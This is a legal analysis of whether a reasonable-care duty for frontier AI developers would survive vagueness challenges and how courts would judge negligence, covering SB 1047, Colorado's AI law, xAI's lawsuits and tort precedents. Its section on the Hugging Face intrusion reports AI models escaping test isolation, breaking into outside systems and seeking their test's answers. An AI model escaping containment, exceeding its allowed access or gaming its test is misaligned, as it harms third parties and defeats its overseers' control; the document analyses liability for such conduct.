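Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which comes from the Constitution's guarantees of due process, US courts refuse to enforce laws that are too unclear. A law can be too vague if it does not give people of ordinary intelligence a fair chance to know what it forbids, or if it gives officials and juries so little guidance that they can enforce it arbitrarily.

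The Supreme Court set out both tests in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside a high school in Illinois, and the city convicted him under an ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session. The Court upheld the ordinance, reading "tends to disturb" to cover only actual or imminent disruption, which people could judge by comparison with a normal school day. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language".

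The Constitution requires some laws to be clearer than others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop that sold pipes and clips challenged a village ordinance requiring a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The shop sued before the village had enforced the ordinance, and lost. The Court explained that it tolerates more vagueness in economic regulation because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and can often ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil, since the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A requirement that the offender acted knowingly helps a law survive a vagueness challenge too. Courts are strictest when a vague law might deter people from exercising a constitutional right such as free speech.

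Most of this favours a law like SB 1047, whose penalties were civil and whose targets could afford lawyers. But under SB 1047, no official could give developers a binding ruling in advance that their precautions were enough. Its penalties could also have reached tens of millions of dollars, and a company would surely have argued that penalties that large deserve the scrutiny courts give to criminal laws.

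### Unreasonable restraints and unreasonable prices

The Supreme Court has both upheld and struck down laws that depend on what is reasonable. The main cases date from a period of 12 years:

| Case | What the law prohibited | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Nash v. United States* (1913) | Undue restraints of trade, as the Court had interpreted the Sherman Act | Upheld |
| *International Harvester v. Kentucky* (1914) | Combining to sell goods above their "real value" | Struck down |
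| *United States v. L. Cohen Grocery* (1921) | "Unjust or unreasonable" charges for necessities | Struck down |
| *A.B. Small v. American Sugar Refining* (1925) | The same charges, in a civil dispute over a contract | Struck down |

The defendants in *Nash*, officers of a company that traded in turpentine, faced prison. They argued that nobody could know in advance which restraints of trade a jury would find undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that people's fates often depend on judging correctly "some matter of degree", and that a person who judges wrongly can even be put to death, as when a jury decides that a killing was murder. The Court reversed the convictions because of errors in the jury instructions, but it upheld the statute.

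In *Cohen Grocery*, the government charged a St. Louis grocer with selling sugar at an unreasonable price. Chief Justice Edward White objected that the law allowed "the widest conceivable inquiry", with no limit that anyone could foresee. Judges who tried conscientiously to apply it had reached conflicting results.

The defendants in *Nash* and *Cohen Grocery* both faced criminal punishment, so that does not explain the difference. In *A.B. Small* the Court applied *Cohen Grocery* to a buyer who cited the price law as a reason not to pay for sugar. It explained that the standard in *Cohen Grocery* had been so indefinite that it was no standard at all, which was just as objectionable in a civil case. A court can therefore still strike down a civil duty of care as vague, though it applies a more lenient test.

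In *International Harvester*, Holmes distinguished Kentucky's law, which made sellers guess what their goods would have fetched in an imaginary market, from the law in *Nash*, which dealt with actual conditions. Under the *Nash* law, "as with negligence", conduct shaded gradually from the plainly lawful to the obviously illegal. Holmes wrote that a large body of civil precedent and familiar practice still made it "comparatively easy for common sense to keep to what is safe".

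An unreasonable price also lacks an agreed point of comparison. It might be unreasonable compared with the seller's costs, last year's price or what a poor family could afford, and the law in *Cohen Grocery* did not specify which. The comparison is clearer for an unreasonable risk, because people can weigh the likely harm against the burden of preventing it and the benefit of going ahead, even if they disagree about how much weight each deserves.

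Holmes's explanation only partly fits frontier AI. The duty concerns a real model and real precautions, and negligence has centuries of precedent, but there is little familiar practice to help a developer stay on the safe side. That lack of practice is the critics' best constitutional argument. It probably won't succeed, because a developer that did almost nothing would still know it risked breaking the law, and courts don't usually require more notice than that for a civil duty.

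### The catch-all for other grave harms

SB 1047's definition of critical harm was more open to a vagueness challenge than its duty of care. The definition listed three specific kinds of harm and then added other grave harms "of comparable severity". The Supreme Court has struck down laws that ended a list in a similar way.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that set a minimum sentence of 15 years for illegally possessing a gun after three convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. Violent felonies included burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, plus any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk" of injury. The Supreme Court had tried four times in the previous eight years to say what that last clause meant, and in *Johnson* it struck the clause down as unconstitutionally vague. In *Sessions v. Dimaya*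 (2018) it struck down a similar clause in a law used to deport immigrants for violent crimes.

The catch-all in SB 1047, which lawyers call a residual clause, resembles the one in *Johnson* because both ask a judge to compare a new case with a list of items that are not all alike. Some of the items in SB 1047 required casualties and others did not. A civil law also does not always get the lenient vagueness test. In *Dimaya*, the Court applied the strict test to deportation, a civil matter, because the consequences are so serious.

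But the central problem in *Johnson* was that judges had to estimate the danger of an imagined "ordinary case" of the defendant's earlier crime, ignoring what he had actually done. Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether the ordinary burglar breaks into an occupied home at night or an empty one by day. He added that the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct, citing *Nash*.

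If a disaster had already happened, a court applying SB 1047 would have been judging a real event. A judge could easily have found a stadium bombing that killed 400 people comparable to a chemical attack. It would have been harder to decide whether a $600 million phishing fraud was comparable, unless the court read the clause as excluding purely financial crimes. Before striking down a law, courts usually look for a narrower reading like this one, as the Supreme Court did in *Grayned*.

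The catch-all clause would have been most open to a vagueness challenge before any harm had occurred. A developer deciding what to test for would have had to imagine every other grave harm, and so would a judge whom the Attorney General asked to stop a release on that basis. This is closer to the exercise that failed in *Johnson*, although the judge would have had a particular model and its test results to examine. Pointing to cases that the clause clearly covered might not always have saved it, because *Johnson* rejected the idea that a vague clause is valid merely because some conduct plainly falls within it. If a court had struck down the catch-all, it could probably have left the three specific kinds of harm in force, since they did not depend on it.

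### Reasonable data security

Data security is the best comparison for a general duty in a fast-changing technical field. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair" business practices, and since the early 2000s it has used the ban against companies that fail to protect customers' data. Congress defined an unfair practice in general terms, with no mention of firewalls or passwords, as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

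The FTC sued the Wyndham hotel group over its data security after hackers broke into its computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which precautions the law required. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the case continue. It held that Wyndham was not entitled to know the FTC's precise requirements, only to have fair notice that a court might find its conduct unlawful under the statute's weighing of costs and benefits.

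The alleged facts made the case fairly easy. The FTC said that Wyndham's hotels stored card details in readable text, lacked firewalls at critical points and used easily guessed passwords, and that the company had not fixed these problems after the first two attacks. The agency had published a guide for businesses in 2007 and filed complaints against other companies with similar faults. The judges accepted that borderline cases would arise but did not consider Wyndham's to be one.

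A frontier developer would have a better argument than Wyndham, because it would have fewer earlier cases and less official advice to guide it, and because the FTC sought court orders and relief for customers from Wyndham rather than fines. But the Third Circuit's reasoning fits SB 1047 well. If a company's own testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and the company then published the weights, it would struggle to claim that it lacked notice. A company that ran several good trials and stopped slightly too soon might succeed with that claim and escape a penalty, but the law would stay in force for everyone else.

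Three years later, the FTC lost a case about reasonableness, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018). An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory in Georgia, had installed file-sharing software that exposed a file on about 9,300 people. The FTC ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the order, finding that it did not tell LabMD to stop doing anything specific and that it replaced the company's whole programme with one that had to meet "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

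In *LabMD*, the court ruled only on the FTC's order. It assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's carelessness was an unfair practice, and did not decide whether reasonable security is too vague a legal duty. A company that disobeys an order can face heavy penalties or contempt of court, so the order must make clear what the company has to do. The judges imagined the FTC and LabMD returning to court with rival experts every time they disagreed about whether the security programme was reasonable, and the court ending up managing the company's computers.

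An injunction under SB 1047 requiring a developer to "take reasonable care" would probably have failed for the same reason as the FTC's order. One requiring the developer to repeat a virology trial with 300 people in each group before releasing a particular model would have been specific enough. In a dispute, a judge relying on expert witnesses would therefore have had to turn the general duty into a concrete instruction.

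### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, was the first state law to apply reasonable care to AI developers in general terms. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a mortgage. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), developers had to protect consumers from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination".

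On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop Colorado from enforcing the act, which was due to take effect on 30 June. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) made six constitutional claims, including one for vagueness. In the vagueness claim, xAI objected mainly to the definition of algorithmic discrimination. The act exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI asked how far back a company had to look, and whether 19th-century prejudice against Irish and Italian immigrants counted. It also asked how "high-level" a summary of training data could be and how many consumer complaints made a "credible report".

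Only two sentences of xAI's vagueness claim address the duty of care itself. In them, xAI quotes the duty and objects that "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" are "undefined and uncertain". Elsewhere it adds that it could not tell when it had adjusted its model enough to comply. But an undefined term is not necessarily vague, and reasonable care has a long-established legal meaning. The act also presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if it met the act's specific requirements, which gave xAI more guidance than SB 1047 would have given. xAI's questions about historical discrimination were stronger, because they resemble the problem in *Cohen Grocery*. People disagree about both how much discrimination the law should tolerate and what to measure it against.

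xAI's objection about arbitrary enforcement was that the Attorney General could both write the rules and decide whom to sue, with penalties of $20,000 per violation, and might use that power against his political opponents. Many agencies, including the FTC, have both powers, and a court would still have had to agree that a company broke the law. Rules would also have made the duty clearer.

The Justice Department joined the lawsuit on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued that the act violated equal protection, not that it was vague. Three days later, a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the parties' request. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces the order, which bars the Attorney General from acting on any violation that occurs up to 14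 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session.

The legislature passed one within weeks. The governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May, and most of it applies from 1 January 2027. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and a defence for companies that followed a recognised risk framework and fixed their own violations. Developers' main duty is now to tell the businesses that use their systems about intended uses, training data and known limitations.

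Colorado still uses open-ended terms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires developers to give notice of changes "within a reasonable time" and requires companies using the systems to offer human review of decisions "to the extent commercially reasonable". The law covers only technology used to "materially influence" a decision, which it defines as being more than a trivial factor and affecting the outcome. Jones Walker notes that draft rules published in October went further by presuming that certain outputs have such an influence unless a company proves otherwise. SB 1047 had no such definition for "materially enabled".

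xAI had 28 days to ask for an injunction after Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If it does, it can still argue that the new law is vague, but it can no longer challenge the repealed duty of reasonable care on that ground. The repeal doesn't show that the old duty was unconstitutional, because no judge decided the question.

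### Other challenges to state AI laws

xAI also challenged California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It argued that the law was too vague and took its trade secrets without compensation, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the lawsuit continued. He criticized xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

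That is only mildly encouraging for states. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of eventually winning, which was less than it needed for an injunction. A duty to describe data also differs from a duty to be careful. Still, developers who sue before a law has been enforced often have only hypothetical examples, and a challenge to a frontier duty might meet the same response.

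xAI has not pleaded vagueness every time. It sued Minnesota in July 2026 over a ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people from ordinary ones, and AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only free-speech arguments. The court refused an injunction, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue, and the company appealed.

Free speech has also been the main issue in the trade group NetChoice's case against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which regulates online services that children are likely to use. The act forbids companies to use a child's data in ways they know, or have reason to know, are "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. NetChoice claimed that the act was vague and that it restricted speech. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed that one part, which required companies to assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful content,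 probably violated the First Amendment. A district judge blocked the act again in March 2025, mainly on free-speech grounds.

These cases suggest that a frontier developer might avoid the lenient vagueness test for economic regulation by arguing that the law restricts its speech. In Colorado, xAI argued that changing Grok's answers to suit the state would alter the company's own speech. A court that treated a model's output as its developer's speech could require much more precise wording. The argument is stronger against a law about bias or offensive content than against one about epidemics and power cuts, and a court would probably see a filter against nerve-agent recipes as a safety device. Publishing a model's weights is a harder case, because a developer might compare it to publishing computer code, which some judges have treated as speech.

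### Drafting a duty that would survive

A civil duty like SB 1047's would probably survive a challenge to the whole law. The main threats are that a court could rule that the duty restricts speech, strike down the catch-all, or refuse to penalise a particular developer whose precautions were borderline. Legislators can reduce each risk in drafting.

Drafters should not make breach of the duty punishable by prison, or should reserve prison for deliberate lies. Courts uphold criminal negligence laws, but they read them more strictly, and a prosecutor would have to explain to a jury what careful developers do in a field with few established practices. Drafters should also make liability depend on what the developer knew or should have known. Read literally, SB 1047's separate ban on release lacked that condition, so developers would have had a much stronger fair-notice complaint about the ban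 than about the meaning of reasonable care.

The catch-all is the easiest problem to fix. A legislature can delete it, as California did in SB 53, and accept that some harms will not be covered. It could instead limit the clause to other events that cause a stated number of deaths, which would include the stadium bombing and exclude the phishing fraud.

A law can also give companies a chance to learn what it requires before they face a penalty. Colorado's new law generally requires the Attorney General to send a notice and allow 60 days to correct a violation where possible. This warning would greatly weaken a fair-notice objection, since a company that ignored it could hardly claim surprise. A correction period works for a missing document or an inadequate test plan, but it would do little good after a developer had published the weights of a dangerous model, so a frontier law would need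 an exception for violations that nobody can undo.

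## How would a court decide whether a developer took reasonable care?

In a negligence case, a court would ask whether the developer owed the victims a duty, whether it was careless, and whether its carelessness caused the harm. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have brought the case and the statute would have supplied the duty, but the other questions would have been much the same. Carelessness would probably be the hardest to decide, because the usual test depends on how likely a disaster was, and nobody can measure that likelihood well for a frontier model.

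### Whether the developer owes a duty

In California the judge decides whether a duty exists. The state's Supreme Court set out when courts may make exceptions to the general duty in section 1714 of the Civil Code in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Rowland, a guest in Christian's apartment, cut his hand on a broken tap handle that she knew about and had not mentioned. The court held that she owed him ordinary care, and listed what a judge should weigh before excusing anyone from that duty. These factors include how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how far a duty would prevent future harm, how much it would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance was available.

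Most of these considerations favour a duty for frontier developers. Several publish documents about the risk that their models might help someone make a weapon, so they could hardly call that harm unforeseeable. Their better argument would be that a duty imposes too great a burden. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), the same court accepted that workers who caught COVID-19 on the job would foreseeably infect their families, but held that employers owed the families no duty because the burden on businesses, courts and the public would be too great. A developer sued over an epidemic would cite that case. The victims' lawyers would reply that a duty in *Kuciemba* would have exposed every employer in the state to liability, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models.

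The developer would also argue that it has no duty to protect strangers from other people's crimes. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced a car off the road and killed its driver. The court held the station liable, even though it had no special relationship with the victim, because its contest had created the danger. The developer could answer that the station rewarded people for hurrying, whereas AI companies try to stop misuse.

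If the model acted by itself, no criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that such a system fits awkwardly into tort law because it is neither a tool under someone's control nor a person who can be sued. But they also cite the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, under which anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care. Deciding to build and run a model is conduct, so the poor fit should matter more for whether the developer caused the harm than for whether it owed a duty of care.

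### Weighing the cost of a precaution

To show carelessness, a plaintiff normally has to name something the defendant should have done. Rane asks whether a reasonable person would have taken a precaution that the defendant neglected and that would have prevented the harm. The best-known way to answer this question comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge full of flour broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew shifted its mooring lines. The barge hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to save the barge.

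Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner's duty to keep someone aboard depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the severity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is negligent if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand decided that the harbour was busy enough for the owner to need an attendant aboard during working hours.

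Suppose a frontier developer could have installed a $40 million safeguard against an attack that would do $2 billion of damage. The safeguard would have cut the chance of the attack to 0.5 per cent. Whether it was negligent to leave the safeguard out depends on the chance of the attack without it:

| Chance without the safeguard | Reduction in expected harm | Result of omitting it |
|---|---|---|
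| 3% | $50 million | Negligent |
| 2.5% | $40 million | On the line |
| 1% | $10 million | Not negligent |

The developer was careless if the chance of an attack was 3 per cent but careful enough if it was 1 per cent, and no available evidence can reliably show which it was. Suppose companies had already released 50 similar models without such an attack. The chance of that happening would be about 60 per cent if each release carried a 1 per cent risk, and about 22 per cent if each carried a 3 per cent risk. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk was below 2.5 per cent, the industry would need about 120 releases in a row without an attack. By then, the early models would be a poor guide to the newest ones.

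The size of the harm is uncertain too. If the starting chance is 1 per cent, the $40 million safeguard is worth buying once the expected damage exceeds $8 billion. If an epidemic killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $10 trillion, and the safeguard would be worth buying if it cut the risk by 4 in a million. Under the formula, then, a developer would seem to need almost any safeguard that works against the worst disasters. But no test could detect a reduction that small, and the burden includes the value lost by delaying or weakening a useful model, which may also be very large.

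Hand acknowledged in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949) that the cost of care was the only one of the three quantities that could ever be estimated in numbers, and that often even this was impossible. California juries do not have to do the arithmetic, because under their standard instruction they decide only what a reasonably careful person would have done. Jurors also know that the disaster happened, which may influence their judgment. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city's precautions against a flood. Only 24 per cent of those who judged in advance thought the precautions were worth paying for, but 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had occurred found the city negligent for not taking them.

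### Custom, guidance and experts

A court that cannot measure a risk can look at what others in the business do. In March 1928 a gale sank coal barges that two tugs, including the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing up the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have sent them into port. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand still found the tugs unfit. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common prudence is "never its measure", because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device.

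Kierans and colleagues conclude from *The T.J. Hooper* that custom cannot override reasonable practice. Custom still counts as evidence, and under California's standard jury instruction, jurors may consider it but need not follow it. Courts defer much more to custom when they judge doctors, partly because jurors cannot easily second-guess a surgeon. Frontier developers might ask for the same deference, but they would have trouble showing that they have a settled professional practice, and *The T.J. Hooper* would give a court good reason to refuse.

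Published guidance can help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that courts may already treat voluntary standards, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of reasonable practice in negligence cases. SB 1047 would have strengthened that effect by requiring developers to consider such guidance. A developer that ignored it would have broken the law, and one that considered it but rejected its advice would have wanted a written record of its reasons. But NIST's framework mostly describes how an organisation should identify, measure and manage risks. It doesn't specify how many people a virology trial needs or what result is bad enough to stop a release. A developer could follow it closely and still release a model that a jury considered too dangerous.

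Expert witnesses would have to address those questions, and there are few experts on frontier models who have not worked for or with the companies that build them. A judge might also refuse to let them put a number on the risk. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court upheld a decision to exclude an expert who had predicted that a small dental-implant company would have earned up to $1.2 billion, because his forecast was speculative. An expert who testified that a model had a 3 per cent chance of enabling an attack might meet the same objection. A plaintiff would be safer relying on experts who could describe a precaution, its cost and how it performed in tests.

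### The four factors in section 22606(b)

SB 1047 would have given the court some help. Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's final text listed four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. Each calls for different evidence:

| Factor | Evidence a court would want |
|---|---|
| Quality of the developer's safety and security protocol | The protocol and its earlier versions, staff objections to it, the auditor's report, and expert opinion on dangers it overlooked |
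| How faithfully the developer followed it | System logs, internal messages, and testimony from the senior staff responsible for compliance |
| Whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models | Rivals' protocols, and evidence of what the rivals did in practice |
| Quality and rigour of the developer's work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks | Trial designs and results, the time allowed for testing, and what managers did after an alarming result |

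Whether the developer followed its protocol would be the easiest factor to prove, because protocols had to set out their requirements objectively. By itself, this factor would reward a company for promising very little and keeping its promise. The factor on the protocol's quality corrects for that, but it again requires the court to judge how much safety work is enough.

The bill would have generated much of the evidence on rigour. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. They would also have had to send the Attorney General a statement assessing how severe the possible harms were and how likely the protocol was to fail to prevent them, even if followed. After a disaster, the state's lawyers would have quoted that statement to show that the company had foreseen the danger. A cautious company might therefore have written as little as possible,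 but thin records would have counted against it under the same factor. Kierans and colleagues report that before the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear industry formally complied with the rules while practising "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. A court would look for signs of something similar in an AI company's internal messages.

None of the four factors covers the cost of a precaution or the benefits of the model. The list does not rule out other considerations, so a court could still have used Hand's approach. But section 22606(b) would not have directly supported a developer whose main defence was that a safeguard would have been too expensive.

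The comparison with rivals could have held the standard down to what the industry already did. Suppose there are five frontier developers, and each runs the same undersized trial, with 20 people in each group, to test whether its model helps people grow a virus. A court that relied on the comparison would find each protocol comparable to the others, even though all five developers could be careless in the same way, like the tug owners. The words "not conclusive", together with *The T.J. Hooper*, would have let a court reject the whole industry's practice. In practice, a judge with no other benchmark may find it hard to rule that none of the world's best-funded laboratories is careful enough.

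The comparison can also raise the standard. If one of the five companies moves to 300 people in each group, the other four companies' protocols become inferior, and their lawyers will tell them so. But one company has to go first, and although it would gain good evidence in its own defence, it would pay for a study that its rivals had avoided. The court would also have to find out what rivals do. The bill made developers publish their protocols but let them remove trade secrets and information that could endanger the public, and a rival would resist handing over the logs that showed whether it had followed its own plan.

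### Causation when somebody else misuses the model

Even if a developer was careless, the plaintiff must show that its carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Hand's figures can help to answer this too. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent would have stopped about five attacks in six, so it probably would have stopped the one that happened. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would have stopped only half of them, which is not enough. Evidence about the particular attack could change this. If the attacker's logs show that he gave up every time a filter blocked him and succeeded when no filter was running, the court would not need the percentages.

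The developer would then argue that the criminal, not the company, was responsible. In California a later crime can cut off a careless defendant's liability, but only if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit that type of act. The state's Supreme Court has applied similar reasoning to stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954) a woman left her keys in a parked car, a thief took it and hit a motorcyclist, and the court found that she had owed the motorcyclist no duty to guard against that. In *Hergenrether v. East* (1964) workers left a heavy truck unlocked overnight, with the key in it, in a rough part of town. The court upheld liability because the circumstances made theft more likely and a large truck is more dangerous than a car in a thief's hands.

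A frontier model that could help make a weapon resembles the truck more than the car. A developer that took precautions against bioterrorists, and said so in its protocol, would have trouble claiming that it could not foresee bioterrorism. Kierans and colleagues go further. They cite the rule that nuclear operators are liable for harm by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and they believe AI developers should be similarly responsible. This is an argument about what the law should be, since nuclear liability has its own legislation.

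A developer cannot blame the model. Mukherjee and Chang point out that an AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and they fear that its independence will hide the human choices behind it. They suggest examining how the system was built and treating its safety features as evidence of its makers' care. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute foreseeability and causation on other grounds.

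### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, which were running with reduced safeguards, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into some of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were looking for the answers to their test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions over five days and said that the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test.

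Two lawsuits followed. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued on 29 September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. California's Attorney General sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, not negligence, but it raises similar questions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value, which is close to Hand's comparison. No court has ruled on either suit.

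In a negligence case, a plaintiff would begin with the warnings. OpenAI's technical report traced the behaviour to May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several occasions on which the company missed or failed to act on signs that its models were escaping their test environments. These warnings weaken the usual defence that nobody could estimate the risk. If an escape would do $20 million of damage and better monitoring cost $5 million, the monitoring would be worth buying if it reduced the chance of an escape by 25 percentage points. A reduction that large would be much easier to claim if escapes had happened repeatedly in recent weeks than if none had ever happened.

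The plaintiff could also name a precaution that OpenAI already had. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the safeguards on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. OpenAI would answer that testers have to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do, and that a careful developer should do this kind of testing. That is a good reason to turn off a model's refusals during a test, but a weaker reason to turn off monitoring.

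Detection alone might not have been enough. California alleges that in September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, the company detected another escape within minutes but left the training run going for two more hours. A plaintiff would argue that reasonable care required automatic shutdown as well as monitoring, and would have to prove that the shutdown would have worked in July.

OpenAI would have several other arguments:

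- **Novelty.** The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). But a developer testing a model's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities should expect it to find one.
- **Industry practice.** OpenAI's spokesman said that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A court following *The T.J. Hooper* could accept that and still find the company careless. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) adds that it is still unclear which standards the industry should adopt, so neither side could point to a settled one.
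- **Shared fault.** The agents also used two flaws in Hugging Face's own software. In California this could reduce the damages but would not defeat the claim.
- **The kind of loss.** If Hugging Face lost only staff time and money, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty in negligence to guard against purely economic losses. This may be its best defence, and it has nothing to do with how careful it was.

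Both sides would argue about the evidence. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that it limited them to events between 7 and 13 July, so the evidence about May and June comes mainly from OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which relies on a talk by OpenAI, instead describes the company investigating first and discovering its responsibility when it contacted Hugging Face to have its credentials revoked. A court could order the company to produce the logs that would settle the matter. OpenAI's later improvements would be less useful to a plaintiff, since California generally does not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident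 to prove negligence.

On the published facts, a plaintiff would have a strong argument that OpenAI was careless but a weaker claim to damages. A case under SB 1047 would have been difficult for other reasons. The bill's rules on release did not apply to a "reasonable evaluation", so unless the state could show that the testing itself was unreasonable, it would have relied mainly on the duties that applied before training. It would also have had to prove an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even though the actual damage was far below the $500 million threshold. The escape would be good evidence that worse harm was possible, but not of how likely it was.

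### Waiting for precedents

Defenders of a general duty expect courts to give it detail case by case, as they did for drivers and manufacturers. This requires precedents, but Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that very few tort suits produce one, because the vast majority end in settlement or dismissal. Rane also observes that few disputes reach court, but she takes this as a sign that people mostly share an understanding of what is reasonable. She may be right about traffic accidents, where both sides can predict the result, but frontier AI companies may settle because they cannot predict it, and each settlement leaves the next company equally unsure how a court would rule.

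Catastrophes are rare, so the cases most relevant to SB 1047's duty would come last. Even a serious incident may produce no suitable plaintiff. Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI over the attack. Its chief executive said the company lacked the time and resources for a legal fight and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing instead, according to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. LASST did sue, but it was not a victim of the attack. It claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources to informing regulators and the public, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. A court might spend years deciding whether that harm is enough for LASST to sue, without addressing how a developer should test a model.

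Courts will learn more from smaller harms. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In a more serious case, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including negligence, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could decide what care the company owed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI on similar grounds over ChatGPT. By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attributed to ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press.

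In these cases, courts can decide questions that a catastrophe would also raise, such as whether a developer owes a duty to people its model affects, whether a person's own decision breaks the chain of causation, and whether the developer was careless to ignore warnings from its own staff. The cases offer much less guidance on how long to test a filter against a determined biologist. A ruling that a company should have stopped a conversation with a suicidal teenager would not show developers how to measure whether a model makes a weapon easier to build.

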